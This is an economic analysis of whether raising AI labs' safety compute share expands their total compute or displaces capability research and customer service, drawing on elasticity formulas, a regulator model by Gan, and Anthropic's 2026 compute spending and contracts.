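If p is the price of a unit of compute and 5 percent of a lab's compute must go to safety, the effective price of a unit of other compute is about 1.05p, because every 19 units need one unit of safety compute alongside them. At 25 percent it is about 1.33p, because every three units need one. Moving from 5 to 25 percent raises the effective price of other compute by 26.7 percent.

If the lab's price elasticity is e, and is the same at every price, the amount of other compute it buys is proportional to its price raised to the power −e. With p unchanged, this means that

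other compute is proportional to (1 − s)^e

Total compute is other compute divided by 1 − s, so

total compute is proportional to (1 − s)^(e − 1)

The table applies both formulas to a lab that starts with 100 units of compute, 5 of them for safety, and raises the safety share to 25 percent.

| Price elasticity e | Other compute (95 before) | Total compute (100 before) | Safety compute (5 before) |
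|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0, unchanged | 126.7, up 26.7% | 31.7 |
| 0.5 | 84.4, down 11.1% | 112.5, up 12.5% | 28.1 |
| 1 | 75.0, down 21.1% | 100.0, unchanged | 25.0 |
| 2 | 59.2, down 37.7% | 78.9, down 21.1% | 19.7 |

A lab with an elasticity of 0 does the same research and serves the same customers whatever the price of compute. It therefore adds all the extra safety compute to its order, as the pure expansion view predicts.

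At an elasticity of 0.5, the lab adds 23.1 units of safety compute, buying 12.5 and taking 10.6 from other uses. For a small increase in the safety share, the newly bought fraction is (1 − e)/(1 − es), where e is the elasticity and s is the safety share. When s is small, that is close to 1 − e, so a lab with an elasticity of 0.3 would buy roughly 70 percent of its extra safety compute and take the rest from research and customers.

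A lab with an elasticity of 1 has a fixed compute budget, so at a given price its total compute can't change and all the safety compute comes out of other uses. That row of the table is therefore the displacement case. The same figures apply to a lab that can't get more chips at any price, whatever its elasticity would otherwise be.

At an elasticity of 2, the lab buys less compute in total than it did before, which neither of the usual views allows for. Much of its research was barely worth doing at the old price, so the lab drops it at the new one. Because the safety requirement is a share of total compute, cutting research lowers that requirement too, and safety gets 19.7 units instead of the 25 it would get from a fixed pool.

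The formulas assume that p stays the same. If extra orders push up the price of chips, as they might if every lab faced the same requirement at once, total compute would change by less than the table shows for elasticities of 0.5 and 2. A real lab's elasticity probably also varies with price, so the rows are better read as types of lab than as forecasts.

### Safety work that also helps with something else

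We have assumed so far that safety work earns the lab nothing. In practice, some of it also makes models more capable or easier to sell, an effect called spillover. Suppose each unit of safety compute helps the lab's other goals as much as a fraction k of a unit of ordinary compute. Each unit of total compute then provides 1 − s + ks units of other useful work, so 1 − s becomes 1 − (1 − k)s in both formulas.

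With k at one half, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent makes other work 11.4 percent more expensive, down from 26.7 percent. A lab with an elasticity of 0.5 would then do 5.3 percent less other work and buy 5.6 percent more compute in total, about half the effects in the table. If k is 1, safety compute is as useful to the lab as any other compute, so a higher share neither makes other work more expensive nor changes how much compute the lab buys. This spillover reduces displacement. If the lab's elasticity is below 1, it also reduces expansion, because the lab needs fewer extra chips to get the same work done.

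Spillover can also raise demand. If customers trust a safer model with more of their work, the lab has a reason to buy more compute at any given price. To keep other uses at 95 units in the example, the lab's demand for compute would have to rise by 12.5 percent if its elasticity is 0.5, by 26.7 percent if it is 1, and by 60 percent if it is 2. Those increases are large, but so is the example's rise in safety's share of compute, from 5 to 25 percent. If the share rose only from 5 to 6 percent, demand would have to rise by about 1.1 percent at an elasticity of 1. These figures don't estimate how much safety work actually raises demand.

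### What is known about price elasticity

Everything in the table depends on e, and nobody seems to have measured it for a lab's own purchases of compute. The closest published figure is for demand for what models produce. It comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open-source model there at different prices, and the paper measures how each host's daily usage changed with its price. It counts usage in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

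A simple comparison across all the models gave an elasticity of 0.55, which understates the effect of price because better models both cost more and attract more users. Comparing hosts of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. The preferred estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, is 1.11. Its standard error is 0.22, so the data fit values from about 0.7 to 1.5.

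The Jevons paradox is the idea that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it, because the lower cost attracts so much more use. This happens only when the elasticity of total demand is above 1. Raising the share of compute used for safety works in the opposite direction. It makes each chip less productive for other work, so it lowers total compute if the elasticity is above 1 and raises it if the elasticity is below 1. Demirer and colleagues think the elasticity of the whole market is well below their estimate, which leaves little room for the paradox in the short run. If labs' own demand were similarly inelastic, more safety work would lead them to buy more chips.

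There are good reasons not to carry the figure over, though. When a developer switches to a cheaper host, the old host loses a sale even if total usage stays the same. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the response isn't anyone's decision. And the estimate comes from daily changes, while companies may take months to find new uses for cheaper AI. The researchers do not rule out a larger response over longer periods.

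A lab also rents chips rather than buying tokens as the developers do, and it uses only some of those chips to produce tokens for sale. According to Tom's Hardware, serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If chips became 10 percent more expensive and Anthropic passed on exactly that added cost, its prices would rise by only 1.5 percent. At an elasticity of 1.1, customers would buy about 1.6 percent less, so the elasticity of Anthropic's demand for serving compute would be about 0.16. If Anthropic instead raised prices by the full 10 percent, that elasticity would be about 1.1. Because customers are already waiting for capacity, Anthropic might sell just as much either way.

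That covers only the compute for paying customers, which was at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending. Research takes most of the rest, and the elasticity of research demand depends on how quickly experiments become less valuable as a lab runs more of them. Anthropic kept buying short-term compute at prices well above its usual ones, which hints that this elasticity is low. But its revenue grew by 47 percent in the same quarter, so its demand for compute was rising for other reasons, and we can't tell how much of the buying was due to low elasticity.

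### Does safety work cause any of the growth?

Someone who believes in displacement can accept all of these spending figures and still doubt that safety work contributed to the increase. Labs bought more compute because they had more customers and wanted better models, according to their executives. Safety work grew over the same period, but perhaps because the labs were richer.

Safety research was also too small to have driven the growth. In mid-2026, Anthropic's safety research used $17 million of compute a week, or about $220 million a quarter. The company's quarterly compute bill had risen by nearly $4.2 billion in a year. Even if Anthropic had done no safety research in the spring of 2025, and had bought extra compute for all the safety research it did a year later, that research would account for only about 5 percent of the increase.

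Anthropic's own description sounds more like displacement. It tells investors that safety research competes with model development for finite compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It doesn't disclose what it spends on safety and calls the returns on that spending unclear. Companies list many risks in documents for investors, so the remark may be partly legal caution, but Anthropic has no obvious reason to invent the conflict.

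Defenders of the expansion view can fairly answer that they claim only a small effect, in which a lab that wants a little more safety work orders a little more compute. That effect would be too small to see in the totals, and their view doesn't need safety to explain the growth. The same prospectus gives this some support. Anthropic says it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, so it has a strong reason to buy extra chips for safety rather than slow its research.

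The compute shortage is a harder problem for this case. Under the buyer's rule, a lab buys compute until the last unit is worth only what it costs. Anthropic seems to have stopped before that point, since it has money to spare and its customers still want more compute than it can supply. If it stopped because it couldn't get more chips, a new safety need wouldn't get it more either. If it stopped for fear of owning too many chips when demand falls, it could buy more for safety, but only by taking a risk it has already declined to take for paying customers.

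## The case that it depends on whether customers or research give up the compute

If a lab can't get more chips for safety work, or won't take the risk of buying them, the compute has to come from customers or from capability research. Customers notice immediately if they get less compute, but new models still arrive on time. If research gets less, every later model is delayed, which also gives safety researchers more time to prepare for it.

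*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* by Gan compares taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research. In its mathematical model, a regulator decides how one lab divides its chips. The regulator wants the lowest possible risk of an AI catastrophe, but can't let customers lose too much or let new capabilities arrive too late. Total compute follows a fixed path, so every extra chip-hour of safety work displaces another use. Gan asks which displacement improves safety more for a given loss to customers. The answer depends largely on how much compute customers could use once capability research is finished.

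### How the model works

The lab splits its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If x, s and i are their shares, then

x + s + i = 1

The lab starts by using 50 percent of its compute for research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, a split that Gan calls full speed. The model covers a "takeoff period", in which AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. The period starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outdoes top human experts at almost every mental task, which takes 18 months at full speed. Total compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold in those 18 months however the lab divides it.

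Research speeds up with the square root of its compute:

pace of research = φ(F) × √(xK)

K is total compute, F is the level of capability the lab has reached, and φ(F) is how productive research is at that level. In Gan's model, φ rises tenfold over the period because better models make better research assistants.

Because research speed scales with the square root of compute, a lab that halves its research share still works at about 71 percent of its old pace. Growth in compute shortens the resulting delay. If compute doubles every six months, research capacity doubles every twelve, and the research a full-speed lab has done by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. That comes to 1.83 over the 18-month takeoff period. The slower lab has to run until the same expression reaches √2 times as much, or 2.59, which happens in month 22.1. Halving research therefore delays the end of the period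 by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if compute did not grow.

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan gives each month a hazard, the chance that control is lost in that month if people still have it. The hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

At full speed, H is 1.39, so P is 75 percent. Half of this hazard depends on time, since a dangerous model has another chance to do harm every month. The other half comes with each step up in capability, however quickly the lab takes it. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the second half of capability development.

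Safety research builds knowledge that proportionally lowers all later hazard. At the starting share of 5 percent of compute, half of the learning, such as what a lab finds out by studying models already in use, needs no compute of its own. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so doubling that share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Customers' services also follow a square root, that of their compute multiplied by model quality, so the last unit of compute they get is worth half as much to them as the average unit. The regulator sets a *service budget*, a cap on the total value customers may lose compared with full speed. Gan's main case allows a loss of 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of average service. No stage of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

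### What each source costs customers

Suppose first that research keeps its 50 percent, so every new capability arrives on its original date, and all the extra safety compute comes from customers. If customers' share falls from 45 percent to i percent, they lose a fraction 1 − √(i/45) of their services. If that loss is limited to 11.5 percent, their share can fall to 35.2 percent, because √(35.2/45) is about 0.885. Safety's share then nearly triples to 14.8 percent, and safety learning runs about 36 percent faster.

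Customers have 22 percent less compute than they otherwise would for the whole 18 months. They would still pass their original amount after about two months because total compute is growing so fast.

Gan then compares taking one more percentage point of compute for safety from research with taking it from customers. Taking it from research makes the takeoff period end 0.11 months later, or about three days. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but it also means the lab spends longer with each dangerous model. With Gan's numbers, the benefit is more than five times the harm, so a point from research removes about 25 percent more hazard than a point from customers.

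Delay also hurts customers because better models reach them later. The rest of the harm depends on what happens to the lab's chips when the period ends. Gan assumes that capability research is then over, which frees half of them. If customers can use all the freed chips, their share jumps to 95 percent, and every day of delay postpones that increase. If they can use none of the freed chips, perhaps because the lab built them into training systems, their share goes back to 45 percent and waiting hurts them much less.

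The table shows both cases for the lab that already devotes 14.8 percent of its compute to safety, with Gan's figures restated as percentage points of catastrophe risk and as percentages of the services customers would have received over the period.

| One more percentage point of compute for safety | Taken from customers | Taken from research, if customers can use all the freed compute | Taken from research, if they can use none of it |
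|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the end of the period | none | 0.11 months | 0.11 months |
| Fall in catastrophe risk | 1.4 points | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Services customers lose | 1.3% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Fall in risk for each 1% of services lost | 1.1 points | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |

Customers are the better source of compute in the first case, and research is the better source in the second. Gan calls the break-even point between the two cases the funding threshold. If a lab that has finished its capability research could give customers more than 63.5 percent of its compute, the next increment of safety compute should come from customers. Below that share, it should come from research.

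The figure comes from how much customers gain when the period ends. Delay is worthwhile as long as finishing would raise their services by less than about 34 percent. Customers have 35.2 percent of compute, and their services grow with the square root of their compute, so a gain of that size would require their share to rise to 35.2 × 1.343², or 63.5 percent. A jump to 95 percent would raise their services by 64 percent, while a return to 45 percent would raise them by 13 percent.

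Customers give up compute when they have the most to gain from research, because that is also when they would lose the most if research slowed.

### How much risk the extra compute removes

Raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 14.8 percent with compute taken from customers, and holding it there, cuts the modelled risk of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Giving safety more compute early cuts the risk further. In Gan's best plan with one change of shares, safety gets 25.8 percent and customers 24.2 percent until the lab is three tenths of the way to the final capability, then both return to their starting shares. This lowers the risk to 52.1 percent for the same total loss of value to customers. A plan with twelve stages, which starts with more than a third of all compute in safety, lowers it to 51 percent.

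Safety work done early lowers the hazard of everything that follows. Customers also lose less when it is done early, because they give up a share of a much smaller stock of chips running much weaker models. Both effects shrink over the period, and so does safety's share of compute in these plans.

The choice between customers and research makes little difference at this budget. If the regulator may also cut research in the twelve-stage plan, the risk falls by a further 0.002 points when customers can use all the freed compute, and by 0.9 points when they can use none. With larger budgets the choice matters more, as Gan's results for twelve-stage plans show:

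| Services customers may lose | Risk if only customers give up compute | Risk if research may too, and customers can use all the freed compute | Risk if research may too, and they can use none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

The less compute customers have left, the more each further unit is worth to them. At the largest budget, a constant plan that takes all its compute from customers leaves them only 4.3 percent of the lab's compute. The loss from slowing research doesn't grow in the same way, so the funding threshold rises with the budget. It passes 95 percent when customers may lose about 30 percent of their services. Beyond that point, taking compute from research loses less value even if customers could use every freed chip.

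### What changes the answer

Gan reruns the model with different inputs, and several of them can reverse the result at the 11.5 percent budget without looking unreasonable.

| Input | Starting value | Research is cheaper whatever customers can use | Customers are cheaper even if they can't use the freed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research's share of compute | 50% | above 64% | below 42% |
| Research elasticity | 0.5 | below 0.31 | above 0.85 |
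| Exponent on customers' compute | 0.5 | at 0.25 | at 0.75 |
| Safety learning that needs no compute | half | at nine tenths | no case found |
| Productivity of safety research, compared with the starting value | 100% | no case found | below about 14% |

The research elasticity is the percentage by which research speeds up when its compute rises by one percent. If it is low, losing a few chips barely slows research. The slowdown is also smaller when research has a large share of compute, because one percentage point is then a smaller part of what research has. The range from 0.31 to 0.85 is not very wide for a number that nobody has measured well.

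The exponent describes how quickly extra compute loses value for customers. With an exponent of 0.5 (a square root), the last unit is worth half as much as the average unit. With 0.25, it is worth a quarter as much, so customers gain less from a large increase in compute but lose more from each unit they give up when their share is small. Research then becomes the better source of compute.

This input can in principle come from market data. If customers buy compute until the last unit is worth its price, an exponent of η implies a price elasticity of 1/(1 − η). Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of about 1.1, which would put η near 0.1. At that value, Gan's threshold is almost 60,000 percent, which in effect means the compute should never come from customers. But the elasticity estimate is based on day-to-day switching, so it is poor evidence of how much customers would lose if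 a lab cut their service for a year. A lower elasticity would make the case for taking compute from research even stronger.

Taking compute from capability research helps less, however, when safety research is less productive, because the main advantage of slowing capability research is that it gives safety knowledge time to build up. If safety research achieves very little, the extra time mostly adds months of exposure to dangerous models. If it achieves nothing, moving compute from capability research to safety raises the risk of catastrophe.

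Spillover changes how much safety work the regulator can order. Gan tests a case in which a unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of research compute. At a safety share of 14.5 percent, research would then run about 2 percent faster than at full speed. Customers would get better models sooner and lose less than the budget allows, so a regulator who knew about the spillover would order more safety work. A regulator who fixed the shares without knowing about it would leave risk 5.4 points higher than necessary. In versions without spillover, not knowing how safety research works raises risk by at most 0.15 points at this budget.

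The length of takeoff and the starting risk are much debated, but they hardly affect the threshold. It stays between 60.6 and 63.5 percent when Gan tries takeoff periods of 9, 18 and 36 months. The starting risk doesn't change it at all, because a lower risk reduces the benefit by the same proportion whether customers or research give up the compute. With a starting risk of 25 percent, front-loaded safety work using compute taken from customers lowers the risk to about 14 percent, and the threshold is still 63.5 percent.

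### How far to trust the numbers

The 18-month and 75 percent figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating AI labs from a group that forecasts AI progress. The group offered the numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both how fast takeoff will be and how hard it is to make AI safe. In the same example, a 40 percent risk might remain if outside assessors capped each company's monthly risk.

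Gan uses that 40 percent to work out how productive safety research is, treating it as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which safety work continues at its usual share. That assumption is Gan's, since the AI Futures Project was describing a different policy. The calculation implies that each month of safety work at a 5 percent share lowers all later hazard by about 8 percent. Over the 18 months at full speed, the knowledge gained would make the final stage nearly 80 percent less dangerous than it would be without that knowledge.

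The fall in risk depends on this high rate of return, which no measurement supports. If safety research is only a quarter as productive and everything else in the model stays the same, the full-speed risk is 97.9 percent, and raising safety's share to 14.5 percent lowers it only to 96.8 percent. That is an improvement of about one percentage point, compared with 17 in the main case. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, runs into the same difficulty with the same kind of model. A regulator who promises both a ceiling on monthly risk and a limit on delay needs to know the least that safety research could achieve.

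The comparison between customers and research is less sensitive to productivity than the risk figures are. At a quarter of the original productivity, the threshold is still 54.3 percent, so customers remain the better source of compute if they can use all the freed compute, and research remains the better source if customers can use none.

Safety learning in the main version of the model also depends on safety's share of compute, so a safety team whose share stays at 5 percent learns no faster when its number of chips doubles. That may be fair if studying a larger model takes proportionally more compute, but it's a strong assumption for a lab that grows eightfold. When Gan lets the part of learning that uses compute grow with the square root of the lab's total compute, the full-speed risk falls from 75 to 59 percent, even though the lab divides its compute the same way. The same shift of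 compute from customers then cuts the risk to 35 percent.

The model only works if capability research has a clear end, but Anthropic expects to need one new AI model after another to stay competitive. If research never stops, customers never receive the freed half of the chips, and the situation looks more like Gan's case, where research should give up the compute. However, the model wasn't built for that situation, and its risk figures assume that the danger ends with the takeoff period.

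A variant in the paper shows that the results depend on what share of compute customers get after research finishes. Gan lets customers have as much compute as they can use while research is slow but returns them to 45 percent when it finishes. The best plan that changes the shares once then cuts research to 2 percent halfway through, gives customers 93 percent, finishes 9.6 months late and lowers the risk to 38.6 percent. Delay appears beneficial because finishing makes customers worse off. Gan calls this gain spurious because a regulator would have no reason to take the compute back from customers.

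The model includes only one lab and represents its rivals by capping the delay at 12 months. The cap is based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted. The longest delay among the plans Gan reports for the main version is 5.5 months, so the cap never affects the result. Real rivals would react before the delay reached 12 months. Customers who can't get enough service from one lab can often switch to another, which would reduce their loss and increase the lab's. Fewer would switch if every lab had to follow the same rule.

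Gan also leaves out the lab's income. The model counts the value of services to customers but has no prices, so it doesn't show whether the lab could afford either option. Taking compute from customers reduces the sales that help pay for chips. If Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 had been 11.5 percent lower, it would have brought in about $1.9 billion less, equal to a fifth of its compute bill for those six months. The company could have made up part of that by charging more for what it still sold.

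### What Anthropic's accounts suggest

Gan applies the result to Anthropic, where at least 73 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That exceeds 64 percent, the research share above which it is cheaper to take compute from research than from customers, no matter how much customers can use. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from slowing capability research, since its customers already get less compute than they could use.

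The 73 percent is a generous estimate of research's share because it includes free users and internal use. Tom's Hardware's 66 percent excludes free users but still includes safety work. If safety takes 6 percent of that, as Anthropic's one-week measurement suggests, the figure drops to about 62 percent, just under the point where the answer changes. It would fall further if much of the internal use is unrelated to research, but some of that use belongs in the count because Anthropic's agents do a good deal of its research. The true share could also be higher than 62 percent, because the estimates for free users and paying customers are both upper limits.

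The equivalent figure for 2025, at least 62 percent, is slightly below Gan's line, so the rule would have given a different answer for that year. The model keeps research shares fixed, but Anthropic's share seems to have moved by about ten points in less than a year. A regulator who used the rule would have to keep checking the share.

Gan's other argument for taking compute from research doesn't need an exact percentage. Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and leaves some paying customers unserved. It therefore seems to value an hour of compute used for research above the revenue that hour would earn from customers, partly because research keeps it ahead of rivals. A regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would value that research less than the company does, and would cut it before rationing customers further. The argument is reasonable, but if low prices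 are part of the reason customers go unserved, the unmet demand is weaker evidence of how highly the company values research.

### The assumption that total compute can't change

Gan acknowledges that the model assumes a lab can't expand its total compute, so its results apply only to safety compute that the lab can't get by ordering more.

How large that part would be is an open question, but the main case involves few extra chips. Suppose the lab starts with 100 units of compute. To give safety 14.8 units and still leave research with 50 and customers with 45, it would need 109.8. On Gan's path, where compute doubles every six months, the lab adds those 9.8 units in about 25 days. If all its chips arrived 25 days early, neither customers nor research would lose any compute, and safety's share would be 13.5 percent. The lab would have to pay for the chips sooner, and the model doesn't include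 that cost.

If the lab could choose how much compute to buy, the price of compute would also matter. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* examines how developers split spending between safety and performance as that price changes. When the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes them safer only if safety has higher returns to scale, meaning that an equal increase in spending on both raises safety by more than performance. Otherwise, developers mostly use the cheaper compute to build stronger models. A compute subsidy might therefore increase safety work and still leave the models less safe.

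Gan defends the fixed path by arguing that labs buy compute long before they use it. A lab with chips it couldn't use would eventually build less, but only after the period the model compares had ended. That period lasts up to 30 months, though, and Anthropic bought much of its current capacity only 12 to 18 months ahead. Chips that a lab ordered when the rule began could therefore arrive before the takeoff period ended.

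New chips would still come too late for the plans that reduce risk the most, which put the most compute into safety in the first few months. A lab following such a plan would have to take that compute from customers or research at first, and could return some of it when the chips arrived.

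## How quickly a lab can get more compute

People who disagree about displacement often have different lengths of time in mind. Over the next few weeks, a lab can use only the chips it already runs. Within a year, it can rent chips that another company has installed, usually at a higher price. Over several years, it can fill new data centres. A safety project could therefore take compute from other researchers in its first month and almost none two years later, if the lab has ordered chips for it in the meantime.

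### The next few weeks

Spending more money doesn't get a lab much more compute within a few weeks. Even after chips reach a data centre, they have to be installed. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that this took about three months. By late 2025 it had cut the time to a matter of weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Neither figure includes the wait for the chips to be delivered.

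A lab can still get more work out of the chips it has. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic said Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cost about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5. Fable 5.1 did typical work for about 25 percent less than Fable 5. The company says it preserved its profit margins, so the compute used per task presumably fell by a similar proportion.

If Anthropic could serve its paying customers' current usage with a quarter less compute, it would free up to 7 percent of its total compute, which is more than safety research seems to use. But customers want to use more, so the company would give up sales if it moved the freed chips to safety.

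Unplanned safety needs cause the most trouble in the short run. If a new model behaves strangely in tests a month before its release, the extra tests have to run on chips that would otherwise be used for other work.

### Renting chips within a year

Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 because its customers wanted more than it had booked in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. That was about half of its compute bill for the quarter, and more than 20 times what its safety research seems to use in a quarter. A lab that wanted to double its safety research could probably get the chips it needed within a year.

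A lab would pay more for chips on short notice, though Anthropic doesn't say how large its premium for short-term compute is. Its revenue allows a crude estimate. Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute in the second quarter and about $1.70 in the third. At the second-quarter rate, the third quarter's $17 billion of revenue would have needed $8.2 billion of compute, $1.7 billion less than the company spent. If the whole difference came from the premium, the short-term compute would have cost about $3.3 billion under longer contracts instead of about $5 billion, a premium of around 50 percent.

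The true premium would be smaller if Anthropic also did more research that quarter, and larger if its models became cheaper to run. At a 50 percent premium, doubling the company's safety research would cost about $1.3 billion a year instead of $0.9 billion.

Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on this compute, but Nolan reports that the loss also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the premium reduced its margins but was not ruinous.

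SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI lab behind Grok, may have supplied much of the short-term compute. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and part of Colossus 2. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites SpaceX's prospectus for the terms, which are $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with either side free to cancel on 90 days' notice. Further deals followed until October. Anthropic expects to have the full capacity in December, about seven months after the first agreement, and its payments will then reach the full $3.1 billion a month.

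Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. To raise safety from 5 to 25 percent of its compute without cutting anything else, Anthropic would have needed about 27 percent more, or the equivalent of 317,000 H100s. Renting a single data centre, Colossus 1, would have nearly covered this, since it holds the equivalent of about 300,000.

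Those chips weren't new, however. Colossus 1 and 2 together made up most of the compute that SpaceX's own lab was using at the end of 2025, so at first Anthropic gained compute that a rival lost. The lab planned to make up for the loss by expanding Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. SpaceX has since rented capacity to Google as well. Rentals like these give one lab more compute without increasing the world's total.

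### Building over several years

In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had committed to spend $895.4 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure, according to Nolan. The commitments run until 2045. Minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026 and about $314 billion by the November filing.

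Signing contracts is fast, but delivery takes much longer. Tom's Hardware lists the dates and exit terms of Anthropic's named deals, and the table shows some of the largest:

| Supplier | Size | When the compute arrives | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | full capacity in December 2026 | yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only if Amazon breaks the contract |
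| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | only if Microsoft breaks the contract or doesn't deliver |
| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion | some in 2026, more from 2027 | no, except on default |
| AMD | probably over $20 billion | from 2027 | only if AMD breaks the contract |
| Google and others | $125–150 billion (estimated) | 2028 to 2031 | not stated |

The chips from SpaceX arrive soonest and are the easiest to give up, so they suit a need that might be temporary. The rest suit needs that a lab can foresee years ahead. For example, a lab that expects to monitor all its AI agents in 2028 can order the chips for that now.

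Data centres are slow to build. In July 2026, the data centre company TeraWulf disclosed a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, which Cape Fear Advisors lists among Anthropic's deals. TeraWulf will deliver the capacity in stages across 2027 and 2028. The leased capacity equals more than a quarter of the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI estimated Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

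Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. Partners would supply the land, the power and the staff to run the buildings, and Anthropic would lease the computing equipment. The company expects the cheaper long-term capacity to replace its short-term rentals.

Power is one of the main things that could slow a lab's access to more compute. Anthropic warns investors that permits, lawsuits and supply problems could delay connecting data centres to the grid, and that chips and data centre equipment could run short, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that in June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify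 or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, but this may not make the upgrades happen sooner.

Chip production is another limit. An AI chip needs high-speed memory and a packaging step that joins the memory to the processor. Only a few companies can make the memory or do the packaging at scale, so a shortage of either can hold up the whole chip.

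### What happens when every lab wants more

A single lab can get more chips by outbidding the many other buyers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five leading labs (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceX's) together probably used less than half.

Epoch AI's later estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips take three months to go from sale to use, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide, and the five labs had 38 percent of them. If chips take six months, only about 12 million were running, and the labs had about half. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative.

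The rest belongs to a mix of smaller AI developers, companies that run freely available models, and businesses that use AI to recommend videos, generate images or control robots. When a leading lab pays more for chips, some of these users get fewer.

The earlier formulas for price elasticity assumed that the price of compute stays the same however much the labs buy. To drop that assumption, let h be the *supply elasticity*, the percentage by which the amount of compute on sale grows when its price rises by one percent. Supply is then proportional to p^h. The labs' total demand is proportional to p^(−e) × (1 − s)^(e − 1), where p is the price, e the price elasticity and s the safety share. Setting supply equal to demand gives

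price is proportional to (1 − s)^((e − 1)/(h + e))

total compute is proportional to (1 − s)^(h(e − 1)/(h + e))

Compute for uses other than safety is total compute multiplied by 1 − s.

Suppose e and h are both 0.5 and all labs raise the safety share from 5 to 25 percent. The price rises by about 12.5 percent and total compute by about 6 percent, while compute for other uses falls by about 16 percent. At a steady price, total compute would have grown by 12.5 percent and other uses would have lost 11 percent, so the higher price halves the growth in total compute. If h is zero, total compute can't grow, and other uses lose 21 percent, as they would in a fixed pool.

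The value of h depends on the time available. It is close to zero over a few weeks, because nobody can build a chip that fast, and it grows over longer periods as factories and power stations increase output. Nobody seems to have measured it for AI chips.

These formulas also treat the labs as the only buyers. If other buyers can give up chips, the labs can expand even when the world's stock is fixed. The next table assumes a fixed stock and a price elasticity of 0.5 for every buyer. The labs in each row raise their safety share from 5 to 25 percent, and nobody else changes anything. Like the formulas, the table comes from textbook economics, not a published study.

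| Who raises the safety share | Price of compute | Total compute of those labs | Their uses other than safety | Compute of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab with 7.4% of the world's compute (about Anthropic's size) | up 1.9% | up 11.5% | down 12.0% | down 0.9% |
| Five labs with 38% | up 9.8% | up 7.4% | down 15.2% | down 4.6% |
| All buyers | up 26.7% | unchanged | down 21.1% | – |

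A lab acting alone gets nearly as much compute as it would if the price stayed the same, because thousands of other buyers each give up a little. When five labs act together, the price rises by nearly 10 percent, and companies not involved in the safety work lose almost 5 percent of their compute. In this example, people are right to say that a lab can avoid the trade-off by buying more compute, and also right to say that the world as a whole can't.

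The table probably understates how much prices would rise in the short run. Google and Meta own most of their chips, and long contracts tie up many others, so a lab can bid only for the rest. But an increase from 5 to 25 percent is very large. If the five labs went from 5 to 6 percent, the price would rise by only about 0.4 percent.

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent that year, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. This suggests that supply didn't keep up with the labs' growth, but it doesn't show how much supply would have grown if suppliers had had more notice.

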